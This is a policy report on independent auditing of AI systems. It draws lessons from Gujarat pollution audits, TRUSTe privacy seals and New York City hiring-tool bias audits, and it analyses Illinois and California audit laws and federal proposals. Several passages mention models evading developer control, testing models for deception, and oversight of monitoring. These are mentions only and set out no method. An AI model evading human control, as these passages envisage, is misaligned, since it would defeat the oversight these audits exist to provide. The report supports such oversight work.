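The bigger obstacle is measurement. In Gujarat, the auditors and the colleges measured particulate matter with the same technology and procedures, against a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Nobody has a comparable way to measure the risk that a model will evade human control, so two auditors could honestly disagree about whether that risk is low or moderate. Paying auditors to agree with the second team would reward them for guessing the prevailing opinion and penalise anyone who noticed something new. A regulator could still check the parts that have a right answer, such as whether the auditor ran the reported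 tests and whether repeating them gives the same scores.

Random assignment also takes more time when the auditor has a lot to learn. An auditor can measure a factory's emissions in a day, but may need weeks to understand a frontier developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complex clients. This seems sensible, although it also gives the auditor and the company more time to become friendly.

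Finally, Gujarat's regulator already punished polluters. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off utilities at about 10 per cent of the plants that later submitted audits. An AI developer has much less reason to act on an honest audit if it faces no penalty for bad results.

### TRUSTe's privacy seals

TRUSTe, an American firm that sold privacy seals to websites, is a closer precedent for AI certificates that companies buy voluntarily. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites that had TRUSTe's seal in January 2006 with sites that did not, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites and checked for spam, spyware, scams and similar problems. Edelman disclosed a seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The paper also examined the seal of a competitor, BBBOnLine.

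| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4 per cent |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5 per cent |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0 per cent |

A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

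For TRUSTe, these probabilities were about 0.17 and 0.38 per cent. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it less after seeing the seal. Edelman's explanation is that dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal and could get one easily. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves, and it earned a fee only when it certified a site. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

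TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings of an earlier version of the study, saying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Those figures show that TRUSTe did some checking, but not that certified sites were better than others. A fairer objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things that TRUSTe's rules did not cover. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still qualify. Edelman answers that users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct, and buyers may well read an AI certificate the same way.

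The study is weaker evidence about payment than the Gujarat experiment, because nobody randomly changed who paid. BBBOnLine charged similar fees to TRUSTe, up to $7,000 a year against $7,999, but it examined applicants more closely and its members appeared safer. The difference could be due to chance, since Edelman found three untrustworthy sites among BBBOnLine's 287 members, where about seven would have been typical. Still, the comparison suggests that a certifier can do a decent job even when its clients pay it. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants, though, and later closed the programme to new ones, apparently because so few sites had joined, so a strict certifier may lose the market even if it stays honest.

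In November 2014 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, announced a settlement with TRUSTe over a more basic failure. It alleged that the company had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it promised between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe had also let clients keep calling it a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. It agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its reviews. It did not admit wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

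TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, said the missed reviews were under 10 per cent of the total and most of the clients involved had a review every other year, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC for failures in its privacy seal programme* (2014). Even so, anyone who relied on those seals was trusting checks that had not taken place. The payment was less than $200 per missed review, which is unlikely to deter a certifier that charges thousands of dollars a year.

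### Assigned auditors and pooled fees

If a regulator assigns auditors, companies can't choose a lenient one. But random assignment could produce poor matches, such as sending an expert in credit scoring to audit a chatbot developer. The regulator can limit the selection to qualified firms, but for the most specialised work only one firm may qualify. Companies would also have to reveal confidential information to an auditor they did not choose.

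Pooled fees stop an auditor's income from depending on one client's goodwill. Brundage and colleagues list possible funding sources, including insurers, funds run by regulators, businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, and a levy on the industry. They recommend more research before choosing one, because there is little evidence to compare them. Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence from finance, where Strobl and Xia in 2011 compared a credit rating agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

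Setting the fee is the hard part. If it is too low, auditors will skip tests, as they did under Gujarat's old system. If it is generous but nobody checks the work, they can do less and keep the extra money. Whoever controls the pool also gains influence, so an industry body running it could favour lenient auditors, just as a single company might. For hiring tools, a public regulator that assigns auditors, fixes the fee and repeats a sample of audits seems the best option, because it comes closest to what worked in Gujarat.

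### Cooling-off periods and the shortage of experts

A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between an AI company and an auditor. Without one, an auditor might go easy on a future employer, or a former employee of the company might audit systems they helped build. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, along with mandatory disclosure of financial ties.

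This remedy would make it harder to recruit auditors, who are already scarce. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialised organisations testing frontier AI for safety probably had a few hundred full-time staff in total. METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had over 100 technical staff. A two-year wait would keep out many people from AI companies, who are obvious recruits. A narrower rule might bar auditors from assessing a former employer and require them to sell any shares in AI companies. It would exclude fewer people but do less to stop auditors from trying to please a future employer. Faveri and Auld recommend training and professional credentials, which would increase the number of auditors without industry ties, though only over several years.

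### Inspecting the auditors

After a series of accounting scandals, the United States created the PCAOB in 2002, a non-profit body that inspects and can fine the auditors of public companies, including some foreign auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. The government would approve this body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

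Inspection is easier to introduce than assignment because the client can still choose and pay the auditor. But it works only if inspectors check the audits thoroughly. Gujarat's regulator already had the power to strike off dishonest firms, but this achieved little until someone repeated the readings. Inspectors of AI audits should therefore rerun some of the tests as well as read the files. They would need the same skills as the auditors, so an inspection body that hired 30 people from a field of 300 would take a tenth of the workforce it was meant to oversee.

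### Incident databases

A public database of harms caused by AI systems could show which auditors had approved systems that later failed. Edelman suggested a similar approach for privacy seals, in which regulators would collect complaints about certified sites, as the US Department of Transportation does for airlines. A database would cost much less than repeat audits, and it would give auditors a reason to protect their reputation with people other than their clients.

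However, the evidence arrives only after people are harmed, and it covers only the harms they notice. A rejected job applicant rarely knows what score a hiring tool gave her. A company that reports its incidents openly may also look worse than one that hides them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that bad publicity can push developers to conceal safety problems. A database would need mandatory reporting, with penalties for concealment, before anyone could use it to rank auditors.

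### Protecting uninvited auditors

Uninvited auditors avoid most of these conflicts because the company does not choose them, pay them or control what they publish. They have also found problems that official testers missed. Raji and colleagues write that NIST regularly tested facial recognition systems for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It measured them in 2019, after *Gender Shades*, and found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

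These auditors need funding, and they also take legal risks, since testing a system may break its terms of use. Raji and colleagues note that an audit system can protect its auditors from retaliation, for example through legal immunity. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours, which would legally protect good-faith research if the auditor follows established practices. The condition matters because a researcher looking for ways around a chatbot's safeguards can look exactly like an attacker, and protection that is too broad would give real attackers an excuse.

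Many recent proposals rely on auditors with closer ties to companies. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, September 2026) lists private verification organisations and outsiders embedded within AI companies among the options. It warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Because a company can end an embedded auditor's access, it makes sense to also give legal protection to people who test products from outside. They would then be free to test a product after an approved auditor has passed it.

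## American laws that require audits and register auditors

In 2026 Illinois and California each passed laws that partly address who checks AI developers. Illinois will require the largest developers to have an audit every year but keeps no list of approved auditors. California will register auditors, but its new laws do not require any developer to hire one. Virginia's HB 797 calls only for a study.

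### One audit under the Illinois law

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Law firms disagree about when Governor JB Pritzker signed it. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives 6 July 2026, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 7 July. Capitol News Illinois reported that Pritzker signed it on a Monday, which fits 6 July.

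The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a small laboratory can meet the revenue threshold through a rich parent company. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

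From the start of 2028, a developer with revenue of $2 billion, for example, must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

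The framework must cover ten subjects, such as the security of unreleased model weights and the risks from models the company uses internally. The company sets its own thresholds for when a model is dangerous. In this example, it promises to test each new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and to release it only after a senior executive approves the results.

The company then picks its auditor. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the company pays the auditor and can replace a strict one the following year, the kind of arrangement that led to false reports in Gujarat.

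The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act. The company may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and may restrict notes and copies. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor who cannot keep copies will find it harder to defend a finding if the company later disputes it.

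The statute limits the audit to compliance with Section 10, although Levi and colleagues describe it as covering the whole Act. Section 10 covers the framework, the transparency report that accompanies each new model, and the regular summaries of internal risks that the company sends to the state. It also bans misleading statements about risk. The duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and the whistleblower protections are in other sections. The auditor can still examine how the company handles incidents, because the framework must describe this and the company must follow its framework.

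Suppose the company released four models during the year, and one went on sale two weeks before its biological tests were complete. The auditor has to report whether the company "substantially complied", explain any material deviation, and recommend improvements. The Act does not define "substantially", so one auditor might conclude that the company failed because it broke its most important promise, while another might conclude that it passed because it kept the promise for the other three models and the late tests found nothing. Either report should describe the early release if the auditor considers it material, so it helps to read the list of deviations before the overall verdict.

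The report must also assess the company's internal controls, name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe their methods and the kind of information they reviewed. The lead auditor signs it. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the work, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

### Who gets the full report

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The company may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. It must keep the full report while the model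 is in use and for five years afterward.

The Act lets state officials request access to that report only "with redactions", so they will ordinarily see the same version as everyone else. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from freedom of information requests. Legislators therefore evidently expected that the state might sometimes have one, perhaps because a company volunteered it or the attorney general obtained it in a lawsuit. METR became more worried about Anthropic's monitoring after reading what the company had withheld from the public, but Illinois officials may never see the withheld material they would need to make a similar comparison.

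An unfavourable audit does not automatically lead to a penalty. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and doing so would require suing over the underlying violation. Violations include skipping the audit, failing to publish a required document, and failing to follow the company's own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.05 per cent of the example company's annual revenue, so bad publicity or the loss of a large customer will probably matter more to the company.

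### California's register of auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two audit laws on 9 September 2026. They impose requirements on auditors, not on developers, although *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) calls them "new audit requirements".

The first law, AB 1405, requires California's Government Operations Agency to open a public register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A firm that checks whether a developer follows California's frontier AI law would have to register, but researchers who test a chatbot from outside, without a client, probably would not. An audit done to comply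 with Illinois law might count if it also assessed controls that California law requires, which is likely because the two states' rules on frameworks overlap so much.

To register, an auditor pays a fee and submits contact details, any accreditations, a description of its services in up to 500 words, and its standard procedures, including the basis for any claims about their accuracy. It does not have to pass an examination. The agency must state prominently on the register that a listing is not an endorsement. But the law also requires auditors to include their registration number in advertisements, and customers who see it there may still take it as an endorsement.

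California's AB 1405 sets stricter requirements for the audit report than for registration. The auditor must state which matters within the audit's scope it did not assess and where it lacked evidence or access. Illinois requires auditors to describe the information they reviewed, but not to disclose these gaps. However, AB 1405 does not require the auditor to give the report to anyone except the auditee, or the auditee to publish it.

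The independence rules ban auditors from checking systems or controls they materially designed or operated for the client. They also ban financial, business and employment interests that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's judgement, but they allow a reasonable fee for the audit.

The limits on job moves between auditors and auditees loosened during drafting. An early version barred an auditor from taking a job with the auditee within 12 months of finishing the audit. A later draft added a bar on auditing a company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* described the committee's amendments as further restricting the "revolving door". Under the enacted law, individuals may not seek or accept a job with the auditee while working on the audit, but they may do so once it ends. The 12-month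 limit on auditing a former employer applies only to people who had a material role there in the subject of the audit.

The legislature seems to have relaxed the more useful of the two limits. A separate ban already stops auditors from reviewing their own past work, but only the general rule on interests now covers jobs they take after the audit. That rule might apply to an auditor who already has a private promise of a job, but the promise would be hard to prove. The change makes it easier to recruit auditors, which may be why legislators accepted it.

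Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct to the agency, and auditors may not retaliate against employees who do. The agency may investigate, remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond, and refer the case to the attorney general. The law does not require the agency to repeat a sample of audits. The agency will depend largely on complaints, and an auditor and client who are both happy with a weak audit have no reason to complain.

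Accountants must also register, but the law deems them to meet its requirements on reports and independence if they follow their own professional standards. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. Accountants therefore avoid a second set of rules, and their existing rules are strict about financial ties. But those rules come from financial work, and an accountant can follow them without being able to tell whether a model's safety tests were any good. How the board enforces the duty of professional competence will determine whether that duty keeps such an accountant from accepting the job.

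### Independent verification organisations

The second law, SB 813, creates a higher status for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating them as independent verification organisations (IVOs), and procedures for suspending those that misrepresent their work or have conflicts of interest. The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) lets an IVO accept market-rate fees from the companies it assesses, as long as the fees do not depend on the result. Each year, an IVO must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any changes in its funding that affect its independence.

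The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls its framework voluntary, and the text states that a developer does not need an audit to operate in California. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists several earlier bills that would once have required audits. An early version of the state's 2025 frontier AI law, for example, required one every year. As of July 2026, none of these bills had become law with the audit requirement intact.

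SB 813 became much weaker before it was enacted. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that under the 2025 version, courts hearing injury lawsuits would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if a state-approved private body had certified its model. The injured person would have had to disprove this. Under the enacted law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case, so courts decide how much weight to give it.

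A later draft would have created a seven-member commission to write two tiers of safety standards, one for minimum legal compliance and one for best practice. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to set standards for fields as different as healthcare, finance and transport. The legislature dropped the commission and both tiers. The agency will instead consider existing standards and consult working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

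The objection was reasonable, but as a result SB 813 does not set the standards an AI system must meet. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides whether the applicant is competent to use them. Two IVOs could assess the same model against different measures and reach different conclusions, much as ProPublica and Northpointe did over COMPAS. The agency could reduce this problem by requiring comparable methods in its criteria.

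### The White House accord and federal proposals

Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reported that President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord on 29 September 2026 covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories included Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers of controls and a "morally binding" commitment. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, more critically summarized the terms as telling the companies to "police yourselves".

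Under the accord, outside auditors or evaluators assess whether a company's safeguards work, and an independent committee of its board oversees the findings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord does not define who is qualified to do this, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the criticism is valid. One signatory could hire a team of specialists for three months and another could hire a consultant for a week, and both would comply. A company that falsely claimed to have had an independent assessment might face an action for deceiving consumers, as TRUSTe did, but a company that bought a superficial assessment and described it accurately would face little risk of one.

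The accord remains voluntary, although Open Magazine reported at the time that the White House was considering giving it legal force. A more detailed plan is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. According to the California committee's analysis, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, receive their results and refer problems to the attorney general. Large developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted materials and access to staff. The IVO would assess whether the company followed its safety framework and also whether the framework was adequate, which the Illinois audit does not require.

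Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed going further. In a June essay that the California committee quotes, he compared frontier models to aircraft and called for compulsory tests by qualified outsiders in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of models that failed. Under a framework Anthropic published alongside the essay, evaluators would publish their own reviews of a developer's risk report and judge whether its redactions were appropriate. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation, still only a proposal, that includes outside testing and evaluators inside the companies.

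The table compares these plans with the state laws.

| Law or proposal | Is an audit compulsory? | Who decides who may audit? | Who receives the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | The developer, within the Act's conditions | The developer in full, the state and public with redactions |
| California AB 1405 | No | The state registers auditors but does not endorse them | The auditee |
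| California SB 813 | No | The state designates IVOs | Not specified for individual audits |
| White House accord | No, but signatories promise outside assessments | Not defined | A committee of the company's board oversees them |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Yes, twice a year | A federal centre licenses IVOs | The centre |

### Whether anyone can do the work

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups told legislators that the AI auditing field was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. On this view, requiring audits now would force companies to pay for opinions from auditors who have no agreed method.

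The staff shortage looks manageable for Illinois because its law covers so few companies. If the law covered ten developers and each audit took ten people three months, the audits would require 25 full-time staff a year, from a field that Brundage and colleagues put at a few hundred people. The shortage would be harder to manage if every employer that uses a hiring tool had a similar duty.

The lack of agreed methods is more serious. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but these do not cover how to test whether a model would evade human control. Desai argues that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each lack part of the necessary expertise, so the best teams will probably combine the two. The delay until 2028 gives them some time to develop methods. A profession is also unlikely to form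 before it has paying clients, so waiting for one before requiring audits could mean waiting indefinitely.

### Compliance and danger

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. However, the auditor mostly checks whether the company kept promises that it wrote itself. Suppose a second developer's framework commits it to biological tests "where appropriate", and it decides that none of its four models needs one. It could pass the audit, while the first company, which tested all four of its models but released one early, has to explain a deviation. The Act also allows penalties for breaking the framework, which gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible.

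The law discourages this to some extent. A company must publish its framework and justify any material change within 30 days, so journalists and competitors can see when it weakens a promise. The ban on misleading statements about risk applies whatever the framework contains. Checking promises is also useful, because without an audit, outsiders would seldom discover that a company had released a model before finishing its tests.

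Even so, the objection is mostly right. A company can follow a poor plan perfectly, and customers who hear that it "substantially complied" with a safety law may not realise that nobody assessed whether the plan was good enough. The federal draft's assessment of adequacy would be a big improvement, provided the evaluators could explain what they meant by "adequate".

### Who gains from the rules

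Regulation often burdens large companies less than their smaller rivals, and some large companies helped shape these laws. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments on auditors' qualifications, audit contents and the protection of confidential information addressed concerns from Anthropic and others. Desai warns that smaller developers will go without assurance if it becomes too expensive for them.

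This objection mostly does not apply in Illinois, because smaller independent developers fall below the $500 million threshold and do not need an audit. Some might still have to buy one if their customers came to expect it. Although two large developers supported such rules, several technology trade associations opposed SB 813, so support was not industry-wide.

California's rules may favour large auditors more than they favour large developers. An established accounting firm can rely on its existing standards, whereas a small research group has to show that it meets the standards in AB 1405. If registration fees or paperwork drive such groups out, the state could lose some of the people who understand the models best. The law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme, which should keep them low if enough auditors register to share that cost.

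### Rules that differ between states

Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork" of state laws, and note that Illinois acted despite strong opposition from the Trump administration. The threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 people harmed in Illinois and California, and 100 in New York. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours in Illinois and New York, and within 15 days in California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), however, argues that the three laws are similar enough to form a national standard in practice.

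A patchwork of state audit requirements is still mostly a prediction. Illinois was the first state to require audits of frontier developers, so a company does not yet face multiple audits under different state rules. It could if other states adopt audit requirements with a different scope or different independence rules. The Illinois law allows a developer to comply through equivalent federal rules, but only if they include audits at least as strict in substance. The White House accord would probably not qualify, because it does not define who may audit. SB 813 directs California's agency to accept, as far as practicable, reports that companies prepared for similar requirements elsewhere.

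Both governors have asked for federal legislation. Newsom called for "robust, national regulations", and Pritzker blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass a similar law. A single federal audit would save companies money, but it would remove the chance to compare different kinds of audit, which is useful while nobody knows which kind works. If Congress replaces the state laws, it should at least keep the parts that are stricter than its own, such as the Illinois requirement to publish each audit report. The California committee's summary of the federal draft mentions public reports only of combined findings, which would not tell a customer how any one developer did.

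## What New York City's hiring audits produced

Employers in New York City have had to publish audits of their hiring tools since July 2023, while the first audits under the Illinois law are still years away. The city was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. Researchers, auditors and state officials have since examined the results, and most of their findings are discouraging.

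### What the law requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers "automated employment decision tools" that employers use to screen job applicants, or employees seeking promotion, in the city. These tools use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a simple output, such as a score, that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the 2023 rules of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, a tool meets the "substantially" test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A computer must also determine, at least in part, the inputs and their relative importance. A points scheme whose weights a manager set by hand is therefore exempt, even if its results are biased.

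If the law covers the retailer's hiring tool, an independent auditor must have tested it within the past year. The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and during the audit must not work for the retailer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The retailer can still choose and pay the auditor. It must post a summary in the jobs section of its website, with the number of applicants, the selection rates and the impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. They can ask for a different selection process, but the retailer doesn't have to offer one. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

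The law sets no pass mark, so an employer whose audit finds a large disparity can keep using the tool as long as it posts the summary. In a made-up example in the department's rules, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. That employer would satisfy the audit requirement by publishing the figure. Discrimination law still applies, but other agencies enforce it.

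### Working out the impact ratio

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The impact ratio for women is

(40 / 100) / (50 / 100) = 0.8

Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. This "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb, since a method can be lawful below that threshold or unlawfully discriminatory above it. Local Law 144 does not include the rule, but most people who read the audits use it to judge the results.

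Suppose another 20 people applied without stating their sex. Under the department's rules, the auditor leaves them out of the calculation and reports how many there were. The published ratio stays at 0.8, but the true ratio also depends on the sex and outcomes of those 20 people.

| The 20 other applicants | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
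| Left out, as in the published audit | 50 per cent | 40 per cent | 0.80 |
| All women, all rejected | 50 per cent | 33 per cent | 0.67 |
| All women, all advanced | 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 1.00 |
| All men, all rejected | 42 per cent | 40 per cent | 0.96 |
| All men, all advanced | 58 per cent | 40 per cent | 0.69 |

An auditor could narrow this range by also reporting how many of the 20 the tool advanced, but the rules do not require it.

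Many tools produce scores and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants. Employers rarely interview half of their applicants, so this measure can miss disparities in who gets interviewed. Suppose 52 of the 100 men and 48 of the 100 women score above the median. The published audit would show a ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20 and 14 of them are men, the women's interview rate is 0.43 times the men's, but the audit would not show this.

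### Searching for the audits

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for audits as a job seeker might, for the study *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). They searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each, along with the employers' profiles on two job sites. The final count was 18 employers with an audit report and 13 with a notice about their tools, with only 11 having both. This count includes two audits that employers supplied when the researchers contacted them. Most were employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the figures are weak evidence about jobs in shops or warehouses. The students also did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

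Of the 267 employers with job openings in the city, 14 had posted an audit. That is 5 per cent, but it is not a compliance rate, which would be

employers that complied / employers that the law covers

If the law covered only 20 of the 267 employers, the 14 audits would mean that 70 per cent of covered employers had posted one. If it covered 200, the figure would be 7 per cent. Outsiders cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool "substantially" assists a decision. Two employers could use the same tool, yet one could be exempt because its recruiters give more weight to a written test.

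Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that had complied but could not call any of the others non-compliant. If the students found no audit, the employer might not use such a tool, might consider its tool exempt, might be hiding a bad result, or might have posted the audit somewhere they did not look. When Consumer Reports emailed the employers for the researchers, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them.

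The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But employers could leave out the ratio for any group that made up less than 2 per cent of the data, and they omitted 20 per cent of the ratios this way, mostly for Indigenous groups. Wright and colleagues also suspect that employers withheld unfavourable audits. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Before the students began, one employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may simply have stopped using the tool in the city.

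An employer has a financial reason to withhold a bad result. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, while a published impact ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that not publishing the audit was the smaller risk.

### What 116 audits contained

The city keeps no public register of audits, so for *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching employers' careers pages, job descriptions and privacy policies, along with auditors' websites. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. Some employers posted new audits at the same web address as old ones, so the old results would have disappeared if the researchers had not saved copies. Although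 the law requires a new audit every year, they found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

Three quarters of the reports used historical data from real applicants, and 16 per cent used test data. The researchers could not identify the type of data in the rest. The rules allow test data only when there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules largely let auditors decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Some audits used a random number generator to create scores for imaginary applicants. Such scores should be roughly equal for every group, regardless of how the tool scores real applicants. Other test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

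Historical data could mislead readers too. The rules let an auditor pool records from several employers that use the same tool, even if the employers set different cut-offs. Several employers had posted audits of HireVue tools with apparently identical results, perhaps because the auditor, DCI Consulting Group, had pooled their data. Readers often could not tell how much of the data in an employer's audit, if any, came from its own applicants.

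At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. The 53 per cent is a share of audits, so it can be much higher than the share of ratios that Wright and colleagues found to be low, which was nine out of 386. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. The most successful group in each of the three sets has a ratio of 1, which leaves 20 that can be lower. If each of those had a 3 per cent chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, 46 per cent of audits would have at least one low ratio. Some of the low ratios will also be due to chance, because the groups are often small.

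Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several these applicants far outnumbered those who had. Gerchick and colleagues recalculated the ratios in the same way as the table above, assuming for each group in turn that all the missing applicants belonged to it and that the tool had rejected them all. On that assumption, which cannot be true of every group at once, 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. When the researchers assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28 per cent. Both percentages are worst cases, not estimates of how many tools discriminate. They show how often an audit with a reassuring ratio had not ruled out one below 0.8.

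Some auditors and vendors nevertheless made confident claims. One auditor stated whether tools had "passed" even when the vast majority of applicants had given no demographic information, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool on anything. Another audit relied entirely on test data and marked every result green, for "clear".

### The auditors' own account

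For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people who worked with the law, most of them providers of audits or related services. The interviewees generally thought the law was well intended but seriously flawed. Those who knew how the city had drafted it said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition of a covered tool. Nine brought up the four-fifths rule as a flawed target that they had to address because their clients cared about it.

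The auditors often struggled to get data. The law places duties on the employer, but the vendor may hold the records and is not required to share them. Some vendors worried about revealing proprietary systems, and in other cases non-disclosure agreements blocked access. Some employers had not recorded applicants' ethnicity or gender because they considered that information sensitive, then argued that their tools could not be biased without it.

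Other clients and auditors filled the gaps by guessing. Auditors often inferred ethnicity and gender from names, which the rules prohibit, according to Groves and colleagues. One client had no data on gender and assumed an even split because the US population is about half female. That assumption can't produce a meaningful impact ratio. Another auditor said the guidance barely mentioned how to sample data, so anyone acting in bad faith could easily choose rows "that would give stellar results".

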